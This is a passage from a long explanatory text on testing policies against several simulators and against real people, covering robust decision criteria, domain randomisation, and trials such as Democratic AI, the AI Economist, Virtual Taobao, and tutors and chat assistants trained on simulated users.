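| Best worst case over the three | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The rule tuned to the forward-looking model performs almost perfectly there but disastrously in the backward-looking one. It sets the interest rate at 1.5 times last quarter's rate, plus a response to inflation and output. Forward-looking firms foresee a series of ever larger increases and change their behaviour at once, so the increases never have to happen. In the backward-looking model nobody reacts to future increases, so the interest rate and the economy swing ever further from their targets.

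The choice of the second simulator matters. In the mixed model, the same rule's loss is 48% above the best possible. Levin and Williams regard a gap of 25% or even 50% as satisfactory, because the loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s. A central bank that had tested the rule only in the mixed model might have adopted it.

Education researchers have formalised this check. Computer tutors often choose exercises using a policy optimised on a model of how students learn, and the same model is then used to predict how much students will gain. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) proposed scoring each policy in several student models instead, using a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each model. A policy is suspect if it outperforms the others only in the model it was optimised on. They applied the matrix to a fractions tutor and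 a concept-learning task, and argued that it can detect both policies that may fail with real students and policies that may help them.

This check requires at least one more simulator, which has to explain behaviour differently, as the central bank's three models do. The check can expose a fragile policy, but it can't produce a better one. Often, no policy ranks first in every simulator.

### Choosing from a table of scores

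Suppose a team has scored three policies in three simulators, with higher scores being better. A policy's regret in a simulator is the best score any of the three policies achieves there minus its own score. Policy B's regret is 10 − 7 = 3 in the first simulator, 0 in the second and 5 − 4 = 1 in the third.

| Policy | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
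|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

A team that optimises in simulator 1 alone picks A. B has the highest average score, and C has the highest worst score. B also has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the choice under minimax regret.

Taking the average makes sense if the team can say how likely each simulator is to be right. These weights need not be exact. If simulators 2 and 3 share the remaining weight equally, A has the highest average only when simulator 1 has more than 54% of the weight. If simulators 1 and 2 share the remaining weight equally, C has the highest average only when simulator 3 has more than 60%. Anyone whose weights are well below both limits can choose B without agreeing on exact probabilities. The team can use how well each simulator predicted held-out interventions as evidence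 for the weights.

The worst score is a better guide when the team has no basis for probabilities, or when a bad result would be unacceptable or irreversible. A hospital that must close if its score falls below 5 should choose C. But a single pessimistic simulator can determine the choice. Suppose the team adds a fourth simulator, in which no policy works and A, B and C score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The worst-score rule now picks A because it scores 0.1 higher than B, the next best, in a simulator where the choice hardly matters.

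Minimax regret avoids this mistake by comparing each policy with the best score achievable in each simulator. It suits an official who will later have to answer for passing over a much better option. Its weakness is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody wants. For example, adding a policy D that scores 0, 0 and 10 raises the best score in simulator 3 from 5 to 10. B's largest regret then rises to 6 while C's stays at 5, so the rule switches from B to C.

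The criteria reflect different attitudes to risk and blame, so no calculation can settle which one is right. The team should choose one before it sees the scores, because otherwise someone who already prefers A, B or C can probably find a respectable reason for it.

### Training across many simulators

If every existing policy is fragile, the team can train a new one on many simulators at once. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised it in 2017 by training a robot's vision system on simulated images with random colours, lighting and camera positions, so that a real room would look like one more variation.

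For a campus policy, the program might draw a compliance rate between 40% and 90%, a rate of infection from outside and a number of parties at the start of each simulated semester, then train the policy on that semester. The policy receives test results but not the compliance rate. Unlike a fixed schedule, it can learn to close bars when infections keep rising after students have tested positive, which is a sensible response to low compliance.

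Training takes longer, because it needs enough runs with each kind of simulated population for the policy to learn from it. The method also maximises an average, so the resulting policy can do badly in rare cases. If the program drew simulator 1 from the table in 90% of runs, training would favour A despite its poor scores in the other simulators. Too wide a range can make the policy overcautious, because it is trained to handle populations that don't exist. The program also randomises only what the modeller thought of. Drawing a different average compliance rate for each run would not have put infected party hosts into the Illinois simulator.

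Recent evidence on customer-service agents is mixed. In the LOGIGEN experiment, an agent trained with a more varied simulated customer held its score when a different language model played the customer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested a different kind of variation by training agents with "strong" simulated customers, who state every detail clearly, and with "weak" ones. To create a weak customer, a program gave each sentence of the customer's reply a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by the word "inaudible". The customer did not know what the agent had missed.

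The table gives the success rates of their larger agent, built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B. τ²-Bench here covers shop requests, and ToolWOZ covers bookings for hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions.

| Customers in training | τ²-Bench, strong customers | τ²-Bench, weak customers (40%) | ToolWOZ, strong customers | ToolWOZ, weak customers (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
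| Weak (40%) | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training the agent with weak customers did not make it better at serving them. Mixing strong and weak customers, or making them gradually weaker, did not reliably help either. The best result from mixing on ToolWOZ was about 3 points higher than the result for the agent trained with strong customers, but repeated runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing details five times as often, but this had almost no effect on success.

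Changing the training method worked better. The agent writes a private note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. Training then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation, so it can reward the turn that helped rather than the whole conversation. On ToolWOZ, a smaller agent trained this way with weak customers succeeded with 76.8% of weak customers and 84.1% of strong ones, compared with 72.0% and 78.7% under the standard method. The gains on τ²-Bench were small for the larger agent.

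Variation in training therefore seems to help only when the learning method can learn how to respond to it. Bao and colleagues used one language model to simulate all the customers in their main experiments and deleted sentences at random. Real customers leave things out for reasons such as embarrassment or not knowing what matters, so the results may not apply to them.

### Optimising the worst case

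A team that cannot accept poor results in rare simulators can train for the worst one. The standard formulation is a robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single set of probabilities in ordinary reinforcement learning with a set of possibilities:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | π, P]

P gives the probability of each next situation after each action, and U contains every version of P that the team considers possible. The inner part finds the version that gives each policy π its lowest expected return, and the outer part chooses the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

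The support programme discussed earlier earns 1 point for each month a claimant stays in it, with γ at 0.95. If a share p of claimants stay each month and nobody returns, the value is 1/(1 − 0.95p). With monthly meetings, p is known to be 92%, so the value is 7.9. With phone calls, p could be between 90% and 98%, so the value lies between 6.9 and 14.5. The worst-case method selects meetings, although calls would average 10.7 if the two extremes were equally likely.

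Solution methods usually also assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst probabilities can occur separately in every situation and at every step. This makes the problem much easier to solve, because the program can work backwards one step at a time, but it also makes the method more pessimistic. If phone calls had good and bad months at random, with 98% and 90% staying, their value would be about 9.3, which still beats meetings, but the method calculates their value as if every month were bad.

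The guarantee covers what actually happens only if U is wide enough to include it, but if U is too wide, the safest policy may be to do almost nothing. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* that work on transferring policies from simulation to reality assumes a known limit on the simulator's error. Engineers can measure that limit for a robot arm, but nobody has one for how a population will respond to an unfamiliar tax.

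The interest-rate results show how the worst-case guarantee can worsen performance in other models. Compared with the rule that had the best average, the worst-case rule lowered the highest loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raised the loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. The largest regret, meaning loss above the best possible in each model, was 3.0 for the best-average rule and 10.2 for the worst-case rule. The mixed model has a high loss under any rule, so it largely determined the choice, much like the pessimistic fourth simulator above. Levin and Williams call this sensitivity to each model's baseline a problematic feature of the worst-case approach.

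### Staying close to recorded actions

A team with good records can keep the policy near actions that people have already experienced. The team can forbid actions that are rare in the records, or subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the data become thinner. Researchers who train policies only on existing records call the second approach pessimism. The penalty on rare situations in the previous section works in a similar way. Stopping training early also has a similar effect, because it gives the policy less time to move away from where it started. Virtual Taobao, the simulated online shop, also limited its policy's actions.

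*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) examines a computer tutor that had given students exercises in a narrow range of difficulty regardless of their ability. A policy based on the Rasch model, a standard formula for the chance that a student answers correctly, assigned harder exercises. The model's own estimate of this policy's value was 0.787, compared with 0.641 for the existing tutor.

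A second estimate reweighted the recorded results. If the old tutor gave an exercise to 10% of similar students and the new policy would give it to 50%, each recorded result for that exercise counts five times. This put the new policy's value at 0.537, worse than leaving the tutor unchanged. Apparently, the records did not support the gains that the Rasch model had predicted from hard exercises.

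Policies that stayed close to the old tutor avoided this error, but they had little room to improve on it. On two other sets of records, the best learned policies improved on the existing ones by an estimated 23.8% and 38.9%. The restriction therefore rules out more potential improvement when past practice was uniform than when it was varied. It can also make a policy seem safer than it is, because a common action may have been used only with unusual people, as when the phone company gave its discount to customers who rang to cancel.

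### Preferring a cautious or simple rule

The economist William Brainard gave the classic argument for caution in 1967. Suppose a government wants to raise employment by g points, and each unit of a policy raises it by an uncertain amount with mean m and standard deviation s. If the government uses a units, the expected squared miss is

(g − ma)² + s²a²

The second term grows with the dose, because a larger dose multiplies the uncertainty. The best dose is a = gm/(m² + s²), which is smaller than g/m, the dose that would hit the target if the effect were certain.

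For example, suppose g is 10 and the effect of each unit is 0.5 in one simulator and 1.5 in another, equally plausible one. The mean effect is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the best dose is 10/1.25 = 8. A dose of 10 misses g by 5 in either simulator, so the average squared miss is 25. A dose of 8 raises employment by 4 or 12, which misses g by 6 or 2, so the average squared miss is 20.

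The argument assumes that doing less is more predictable. In a growing epidemic, doing nothing may have the most uncertain result, and a strict early measure can narrow the range of outcomes. A policy that is cautious in one model can also be risky in another. Levin and Williams discuss work by Marc Giannoni, who looked for interest-rate rules that would tolerate errors in the forward-looking model's parameters. His rules tied the interest rate to its past values even more closely than the optimal rule did, and such rules make the economy unstable in the backward-looking model.

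A simple rule has fewer adjustable numbers, so an optimiser has fewer ways to fit it to one simulator's errors. The rule with the best average in the earlier table sets the interest rate at

0.6 × last quarter's rate + 1.2 × inflation + 1.1 × output gap

where the output gap is output minus the level the economy can sustain. Its average loss is 17% above the best possible. Doubling the adjustable numbers from three to six left the figure at 17%, while removing last quarter's rate raised it to 30%. Three was enough here and two was too few.

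Simplicity alone does not make a rule robust. In the table, the rules that Levin and Williams tuned to a single model also had only three adjustable numbers, and some of them failed badly on the other models. Tuning a simple rule on all three models made it more robust.

They also offer a test for whether a compromise exists, which they call fault tolerance. The team takes the best rule for each model, changes one number at a time, and plots how quickly the loss grows. If the loss stays low over a range that all the models share, a rule in that range will probably do well in all of them. Such ranges existed when the central bank cared about both inflation and output. When it cared only about inflation and steady interest rates, the best rule for the forward-looking model barely responded to output, while the best rule for the backward-looking model responded strongly. With the same weight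 on steady interest rates, even the best compromise then had losses 38% to 127% above the best possible. A team in that position needs evidence about which model is right, because more searching will not help.

### When all the simulators share an error

None of these methods can detect a mistake that every simulator makes. If all three simulators in the earlier table overrate B by 4 points, its real scores are 3, 2 and 0, but the average and minimax regret still pick B.

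Adding simulators gives less protection when their errors are correlated. If their errors about a policy are independent, averaging ten simulators shrinks the typical error by 68%. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten shrinks it by only 26%, and adding more can never shrink it by more than 29%. Ten sets of personas played by the same language model probably have highly correlated errors.

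Levin and colleagues found in 1999 that monetary policy rules which adjust the interest rate from its previous level did well across a fairly wide range of models. All of those models assumed rational expectations, and Thomas Sargent suggested that the result might only reflect how similar they were. The same rules typically turned out to make a backward-looking model unstable.

Levin and Williams therefore tested their own compromise in five further models. With the weights used in the table, its loss was 5% to 52% above the best possible. They call this kind of result reasonable but not stellar. All five models still assume that policy works mainly through interest rates.

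For the fractions tutor, researchers used the Robust Evaluation Matrix to choose a policy that gave pupils the quickest exercises first and skipped skills they had probably mastered. Student models fitted to earlier data predicted that this policy would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points compared with the existing policy. In a trial with 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the existing one.

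The models made different assumptions about how pupils learn, but all of them used exercise times from earlier classes. Pupils in those classes had usually done the quick exercises after a lot of practice. New pupils who started with the same exercises took much longer, so the advantage of doing quick ones first largely disappeared. The new pupils also differed from the earlier ones. None of the models accounted for these differences, so their agreement made the forecast look safer than it was.

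Before trusting agreement between simulators, a team should list what they have in common, including their data sources. For each shared assumption, it can check whether the candidate policy would make it false. There was an obvious risk, for example, that timings recorded under one order of exercises would not hold under an order nobody had tried.

### The case for not optimising

Some researchers conclude that planners should stop looking for the best policy when they cannot agree on a model or on probabilities, a condition known as deep uncertainty. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions under which it fails. Planners then revise the plan, add a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, or accept the risk.

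If a score of 4 is good enough, B and C in the earlier table both pass in all three simulators, while A fails in simulators 2 and 3. Analysts using this approach would not start by asking whether B beats C. For A, they would ask what simulators 2 and 3 have in common, and whether officials could notice those conditions in time to abandon the policy.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a 16-month project with a university's emergency-preparedness team, mainly five officials. The first simulator had 100 personas reacting to a lockdown announcement online. The officials doubted its usefulness because nobody could check it against real behaviour. The project then moved to simulating evacuation of the stadium used for graduation, an annual event that everyone could watch.

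Mistakes in the early versions helped officials notice what was missing. One official saw simulated students all moving at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities who would need a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate might bring at least two relatives. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the worst congestion formed near the family seating, where students went to find their relatives. The final simulator had about 13,000 people, including families. GPT-4.1 made their decisions, and a fixed program moved them around the stadium. The simulation of an ordinary exit matched the officials' experience, and they then used the simulator to explore storms and bomb threats.

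The project led to three proposals. The officials adopted two, which were to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The third, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner, went to a feasibility review. None of the three has been tested in an emergency, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the changes make people safer.

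*WhatIf* (2026) extends this idea with a simulator of more than 12,000 people that officials can interrupt. For instance, they can change an announcement halfway through an evacuation and read why simulated people changed direction.

Supporters of optimisation can reasonably reply that this kind of exploration usually includes some optimisation. Li and colleagues compared options by the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave. The north-west exit cut that time by 23.0%, while moving volunteers, one of the officials' main early ideas, made little difference. When an official suggested a gate behind the stage, it performed worse in the simulator than the north-west exit, and the team dropped it. The team was in effect searching over a handful of policies, and dropping the gate required as much trust in the simulator's ranking as choosing it would have.

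As well as searching for the plan with the highest score, an optimiser can search for the combination of crowd, weather and blocked exits under which a given plan performs worst. Officials who refuse to calculate still choose a plan, relying on a model in their heads that nobody can inspect.

How to resolve this disagreement depends on whether the planners agree on an objective and have a simulator that has ranked similar policies correctly. A traffic department with years of trials may have both, and it can reverse a bad signal plan within a day. An emergency team planning for a bomb threat has neither. It can reasonably use an optimiser to suggest plans and expose weak points, but it shouldn't adopt a plan just because the optimiser ranked it first.

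### Preconditions for simulating a society

In April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argued that some simulations should not inform policy at all unless they meet certain conditions. They worry about misuse as well as error. A simulator of a crowded event can help officials plan an evacuation, but it can also help an attacker cause the most harm. They propose three preconditions for simulations of whole societies built from language models:

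- Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Historical data on such groups partly reflect past discrimination, so the team must also check the simulator against what members of the group report. If it can't, it should leave the group out of the simulator's scope and say so prominently.
- Do not simulate people without their participation. Those affected should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and they should be able to contest the interpretation before it shapes a recommendation.
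- Do not simulate without accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulator, chose the scenarios and validated it. The party that commissions a simulator should not control its validation.

The third precondition matters for choosing between policies because whoever selects the simulators can decide the result. In the earlier table, the worst-score rule picks C, but it picks B without simulator 3. Anyone who saw only the final choice couldn't tell that leaving out a simulator had changed it.

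The second is harder to apply. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between a simulator and a community's own account as a failure of the model. Communities often know things that modellers miss, as the officials' comments about families and ramps suggest. But people also misjudge what they will do under a rule they have never lived with, so a divergence should prompt an investigation rather than be taken as proof that the model is wrong. Participation also takes time. The University of Illinois had only a few weeks before its students returned, although an hour with some of them might have been enough to learn about the parties.

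## Trying the policy on real people

If every simulator makes the same mistake, only a trial on real people can reveal it. A trial also shows the policy's real value in at least one setting, so a team can measure the sim-to-real gap. Many trials use online games played for small sums of money. Others have taken place on a shopping site and in an educational game.

### Democratic AI

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used reinforcement learning to look for a way of sharing money that most people would vote for. The team, mainly from DeepMind, tested it in a four-player investment game.

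In each of ten rounds, one "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Each player decides how many coins to pay into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule splits it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin paid in, so each player earns the most by paying in nothing.

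The experiment compared the learned rule with three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the head player pays in 5 of their 10 coins and each tail player pays in their 2 coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
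| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of one's own coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player pays in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. When Koster and colleagues tried this rule on people, tail players in unequal groups quickly learned to pay in more, but head players did not. A popular rule has to help the tail players without losing the head player's contributions.

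The simulated players were neural networks that Koster and colleagues trained on games played by about 4,000 earlier participants to predict how many coins a person would pay in next. A formula determined their votes, making them more likely to choose a rule the more it paid them relative to their own coins. In pilot games, this relative payout had been the best predictor of people's votes.

The policy was another neural network, which set each player's share of the fund from that round's coins and payments. Reinforcement learning adjusted it over about ten million simulated games to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. Koster and colleagues then tested it on people, added the new data to the simulator and trained again. The final rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but gives almost nothing to players who pay in less than about half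 their coins.

In the main trial, new groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, then voted for one of them. If three of the four players chose a rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing it again for money, so nobody could gain by voting tactically. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

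### How well the simulator predicted the votes

The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also lists how the simulated players voted. Averaged over the five levels of inequality, the learned rule won 63.7%, 54.5% and 51.5% of simulated votes against the three rivals. It won slightly larger shares with real people, although the optimiser's curse would suggest smaller ones. The voting formula may explain this, because Koster and colleagues set by hand how strongly payouts affected simulated votes, and a low setting pulls every predicted share towards 50%.

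The averages hide a weakness, which appears in the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule.

| Coins for each tail player | Simulated votes for the learned rule | Real votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulator predicted nearly the same narrow win at every level of inequality, but real support varied by 21 points. Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions and found no reliable preference for either rule. A planner with a very unequal population would therefore have little reason to choose the learned rule over the liberal egalitarian one.

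The paper reports 2,508 participants, but the votes listed in the preprint add up to 3,284. Leaving out the strict egalitarian contest brings the total to 2,508. The vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule, calculated from the same list, is also 53.8% rather than 54.5%. Neither difference changes the conclusion.

### Imitated players against rational ones

Koster and colleagues also tested how much the behaviour model mattered. They trained a second rule in the same way, but with "rational" players in place of the imitated ones. The rational players knew exactly how the rule worked and adjusted their payments each round to raise their own immediate return. Both kinds of player voted by the same formula, so the two simulators differed only in how players decided how much to pay in.

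When 736 new participants tried both rules, 57.2% voted for the one trained on imitated players. The other rule paid mainly the tail players, who have three of the four votes. But real head players soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank so much that the tail players lost out too.

When all players started with equal coins, the two rules behaved almost identically and the vote was about even, with 47.9% for the rule trained on imitated players. So the simpler behaviour model was good enough in that case. In the preprint's figures, the imitation-trained rule won about 66% of votes when tail players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 53% when they had 2 or 4.

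This is unusually direct evidence that a more faithful behaviour model can produce a better policy. It doesn't show that imitation always beats goal-seeking agents, because the rational players here considered only the current round, whereas the workers in the AI Economist planned over several tax years. The players trained by imitation had also learned from games under many sharing rules, an advantage that a finance ministry with records of only one tax system would not have.

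### Managing a common pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) moved to a game in which early decisions affect later ones. A manager starts with a pool of 200 units and allots some to each of four players every round. Players keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The pool can hold at most 200 units, and the game ends if it is emptied.

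They again trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained the manager to maximise the total that players kept. In the first trial, 160 groups played for up to 40 rounds, 40 groups under each of four managers. The trained manager produced a total about 150% greater than that of the best alternative, which gave players units in proportion to what each had last returned.

The proportional manager gave nothing to a player who had returned nothing, which left that player with nothing to return and so shut them out. The pool lasted all 40 rounds in 60% of its games, but never with all four players still taking part. The trained manager kept the pool going in 65% of games, and all four players were still active in just over half of those. It typically withheld units from a selfish player for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer.

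The simulator's predictions closely matched the human results for all four managers. It then passed a harder test. Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that copied the trained manager's main habit: proportional shares when the pool is low, and equal shares when it is full. The weight on equal shares was

(pool / 200)²²

which is 10% at a pool of 180, 32% at 190 and 100% at 200. The simulated players had learned from no games under this rule, yet they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the trained manager. The test was somewhat easier than it sounds, because the training data included many fixed mixtures of proportional and equal shares.

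Once the manager was retrained on the new human data, players earned more under it than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They still preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly account for that preference, because they explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the trained manager's objective.

The simulator predicted that games under the first trained manager would last 271 rounds on average, but the human games stopped at 40, so this prediction remains untested.

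A much simpler behaviour model can also produce a policy that works in a game. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) simulated players with a short formula fitted to human data. Players in groups of 16 chose whether to pay a small cost to benefit their neighbours in a network, and a trained planner suggested which links to make or break. By the last round, 77.7% of people were cooperating under the planner, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed. The planner connected selfish players to small groups of cooperators instead of isolating them.

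### The AI Economist's taxes with human players

Zheng and colleagues tried a tax schedule from an early version of the AI Economist on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games in a simplified version of the Gather-Trade-Build world under four systems: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez formula and the AI Economist's fixed schedule. Each person earned $5 plus up to $10 depending on how well they did. People produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

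The AI schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It beat all three alternatives on a measure that gave poorer players more weight. In simulation, a version that could change its rates every tax year had beaten the Saez formula by 16% on the first measure. The trial used a fixed schedule, so it did not test whether that gain holds with real people.

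Human players blocked one another's way to wood and stone and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers had removed trading from the game because they couldn't design a usable interface for it. Its absence may have encouraged this behaviour, since a player who cannot buy or sell has less reason to let others gather materials. Trading was also a large part of why the AI taxes beat the formula in simulation, so the trial left out the interaction that most needed testing.

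The analysis excluded 14 of 125 games because their total production fell below 1,000 coins, a cut-off meant to remove games with lost connections or idle players. But bad taxes and blocking can also lower production, so excluding games based on their production could hide the failures a trial is meant to find.

### Search results on a shopping site

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) optimised the search engine of Taobao, one of the world's largest shopping sites. They built simulated shoppers from hundreds of millions of customer records, using adversarial imitation. After each search, the engine ranked the goods, and the shopper bought something, turned the page or left. The engine received a reward of 1 for each purchase.

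Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily do well with the simulated shoppers and badly with real ones. The simulator was more accurate for policies close to the old one, but staying close to the old policy leaves little room for improvement. They could not measure how far a new policy was from the old one because they did not have the old policy.

They instead limited the size of the engine's actions, using past actions as a guide. An action is a list of numbers that sets how the engine ranks goods, and its size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. This limit is crude because actions of the same size can rank goods very differently. If the old engine gave price a weight of 3 and popularity a weight of 4, the action's size was 5. Weights of 4 for price and −3 for popularity have the same size, but would push popular goods down the page.

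The new policy raised revenue on the real site by more than 2% compared with a conventional method that learned directly from past data. This trial was more realistic than any of the games because it involved ordinary shoppers in their usual setting. But revenue was also the policy's objective, and higher revenue doesn't show that shoppers found better goods or avoided purchases they regretted.

### Choosing lessons for pupils

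In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues worked on Refraction, a game that teaches fractions by having children split laser beams to power spaceships. Many children gave up early, so the researchers looked for a better order of levels. At six points in the game, their policy chose the next set of levels based on how the child had played so far.

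They fitted several models of the players to past records, derived a policy from each, and estimated its value by reweighting the recorded results. Adding hidden states, the unobserved conditions a player might be in, improved predictions of new players' behaviour up to 20 states, but the estimated value of the policy peaked at 10. The larger models probably captured details of play that didn't affect which levels should come next. Choosing the simulator by predictive accuracy would therefore have led to a worse policy.

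In a trial with 2,000 students, the best policy scored 32% higher on concept completion than both a random order and the game designers' own order. These were weak baselines, since the designers' order had performed poorly even against a random one. The score measured how far children got before quitting, not how much they learned about fractions.

Results across studies are mixed. *Where's the Reward?* (2019), by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, reviewed experiments that compared learned teaching policies with simpler ones. The learned policies did significantly better in just over half of the studies, and the most successful work constrained the policies using ideas from the psychology of learning. The trial of the fractions tutor described in the previous section found no improvement.

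### Assistants trained on simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues repeated Democratic AI's central comparison using chatbots. They trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was that same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

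They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. At each turn, both assistants replied, and the participant picked the better reply. The table compares these choices with scores out of 100 that language models gave the assistants in simulated conversations.

| Simulated user in training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Share of human choices won against the untrained assistant |
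|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no more than the untrained version (95% interval for its share of choices, 46.5% to 54.9%). When people compared it directly with the assistant trained on real messages, they chose the latter 57.3% of the time. Testing with the role-playing user alone would have shown no difference between the two trained assistants. A second simulator did show a difference, but it still gave the weaker assistant a 12-point gain that people didn't notice.

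Suh and colleagues also tried more realistic role-playing users, which began with a real person's first message or had varied personalities. Assistants trained with these users did better on a benchmark built from real conversations, but not as well as the assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real messages. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant gain, while using a larger model for the user trained on real messages did. The human trial included only the simplest role-playing user, so these comparisons still need testing on people.

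The trial covered writing tasks with an assistant far smaller than current commercial ones. Each conversation also continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so neither assistant had to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The trial therefore did not reproduce the experience of a customer who spends twenty minutes with one poor assistant.

### Designing the trial

A policy should be tested against the best alternative the team can find, since almost anything can beat a weak one. Koster and colleagues used the simulator to search for the strongest rival among a range of sharing rules. They also trained 61 experienced players for up to an hour and paid them £2 per vote to divide the fund by hand. The learned rule won 63.3% of votes against these players. McKee and colleagues compared their planner with a hand-written strategy that clusters cooperators together, under which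 cooperation ended at 61.2%. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) had earlier reported that a related strategy raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. The two experiments differed in design, but the gap is large enough to justify checking whether McKee and colleagues' baseline had a fair chance.

A simple rule that imitates the learned policy is another useful comparison. In both the common-pool game and the network game, such a rule performed about as well as the learned policy in at least one trial. If the simple rule does equally well, officials can adopt a policy that people can read and check.

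Participants should be people whose behaviour was not used to build the simulator. Otherwise the trial partly tests how well the simulator fits the data it was built from. Participants may need practice, because the behaviour of confused beginners is a poor guide to how people will behave in a system they use every year. Assigning groups to policies at random, and running the policies over the same period, keeps researchers from mistaking a change in the pool of recruits for an effect of the policy.

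People also need time to adapt. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, found that a default encouraging people to take less from a shared resource worked only temporarily. Stopping the trial early would have made the default look successful. Other effects grow over time. When 80 groups played three common-pool games in a row, the total under the trained manager rose from the first game to the third, while the total under the proportional rule fell. A team should report the final rounds separately and treat the result as provisional if behaviour is still changing when the trial ends.

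The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose two policies compete by vote, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real majority at the usual 5% level of significance. It needs about

n = 1.96 / d²

independent votes, where d is the difference between the true share and one half. A true share of 60% requires about 200 votes, and 54.5% requires about 970. Members of a group share the same game, so their votes are not independent. If the votes of any two members have a correlation of 0.2, a trial with groups of four needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many people, or about 1,550 in the second case.

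Koster and colleagues fixed their sample sizes in advance and recruited more than twice as many people for the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, which the simulator had predicted would be the closest. A simulator is useful for this kind of planning, but the team should base d on the smallest majority that would persuade the planner to switch, rather than on the simulator's forecast. The forecast share of 51.5% would have required about 8,700 independent votes.

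Before the trial, the team should freeze the simulator and publicly register its predictions for every policy being tested, including the baseline. The simulation should copy the trial's length, group sizes and payments, so that differences in these do not add to the gap between simulated and real results. In the following invented example, a team registers predictions for the share of people who cooperate, then runs the trial.

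| Policy | Simulated | Real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Optimised rule | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Gain from switching | 20 points | 12 points | 8 points |

The optimised rule is better, but the simulator overstated the gain by 8 points. Also testing a randomly chosen candidate rule would help explain why. If its gap is also about 10 points, the extra 8 probably come from optimisation, which selected a rule that the simulator happened to overestimate. If its gap is 18 points, the simulator probably overestimates unfamiliar rules in general.

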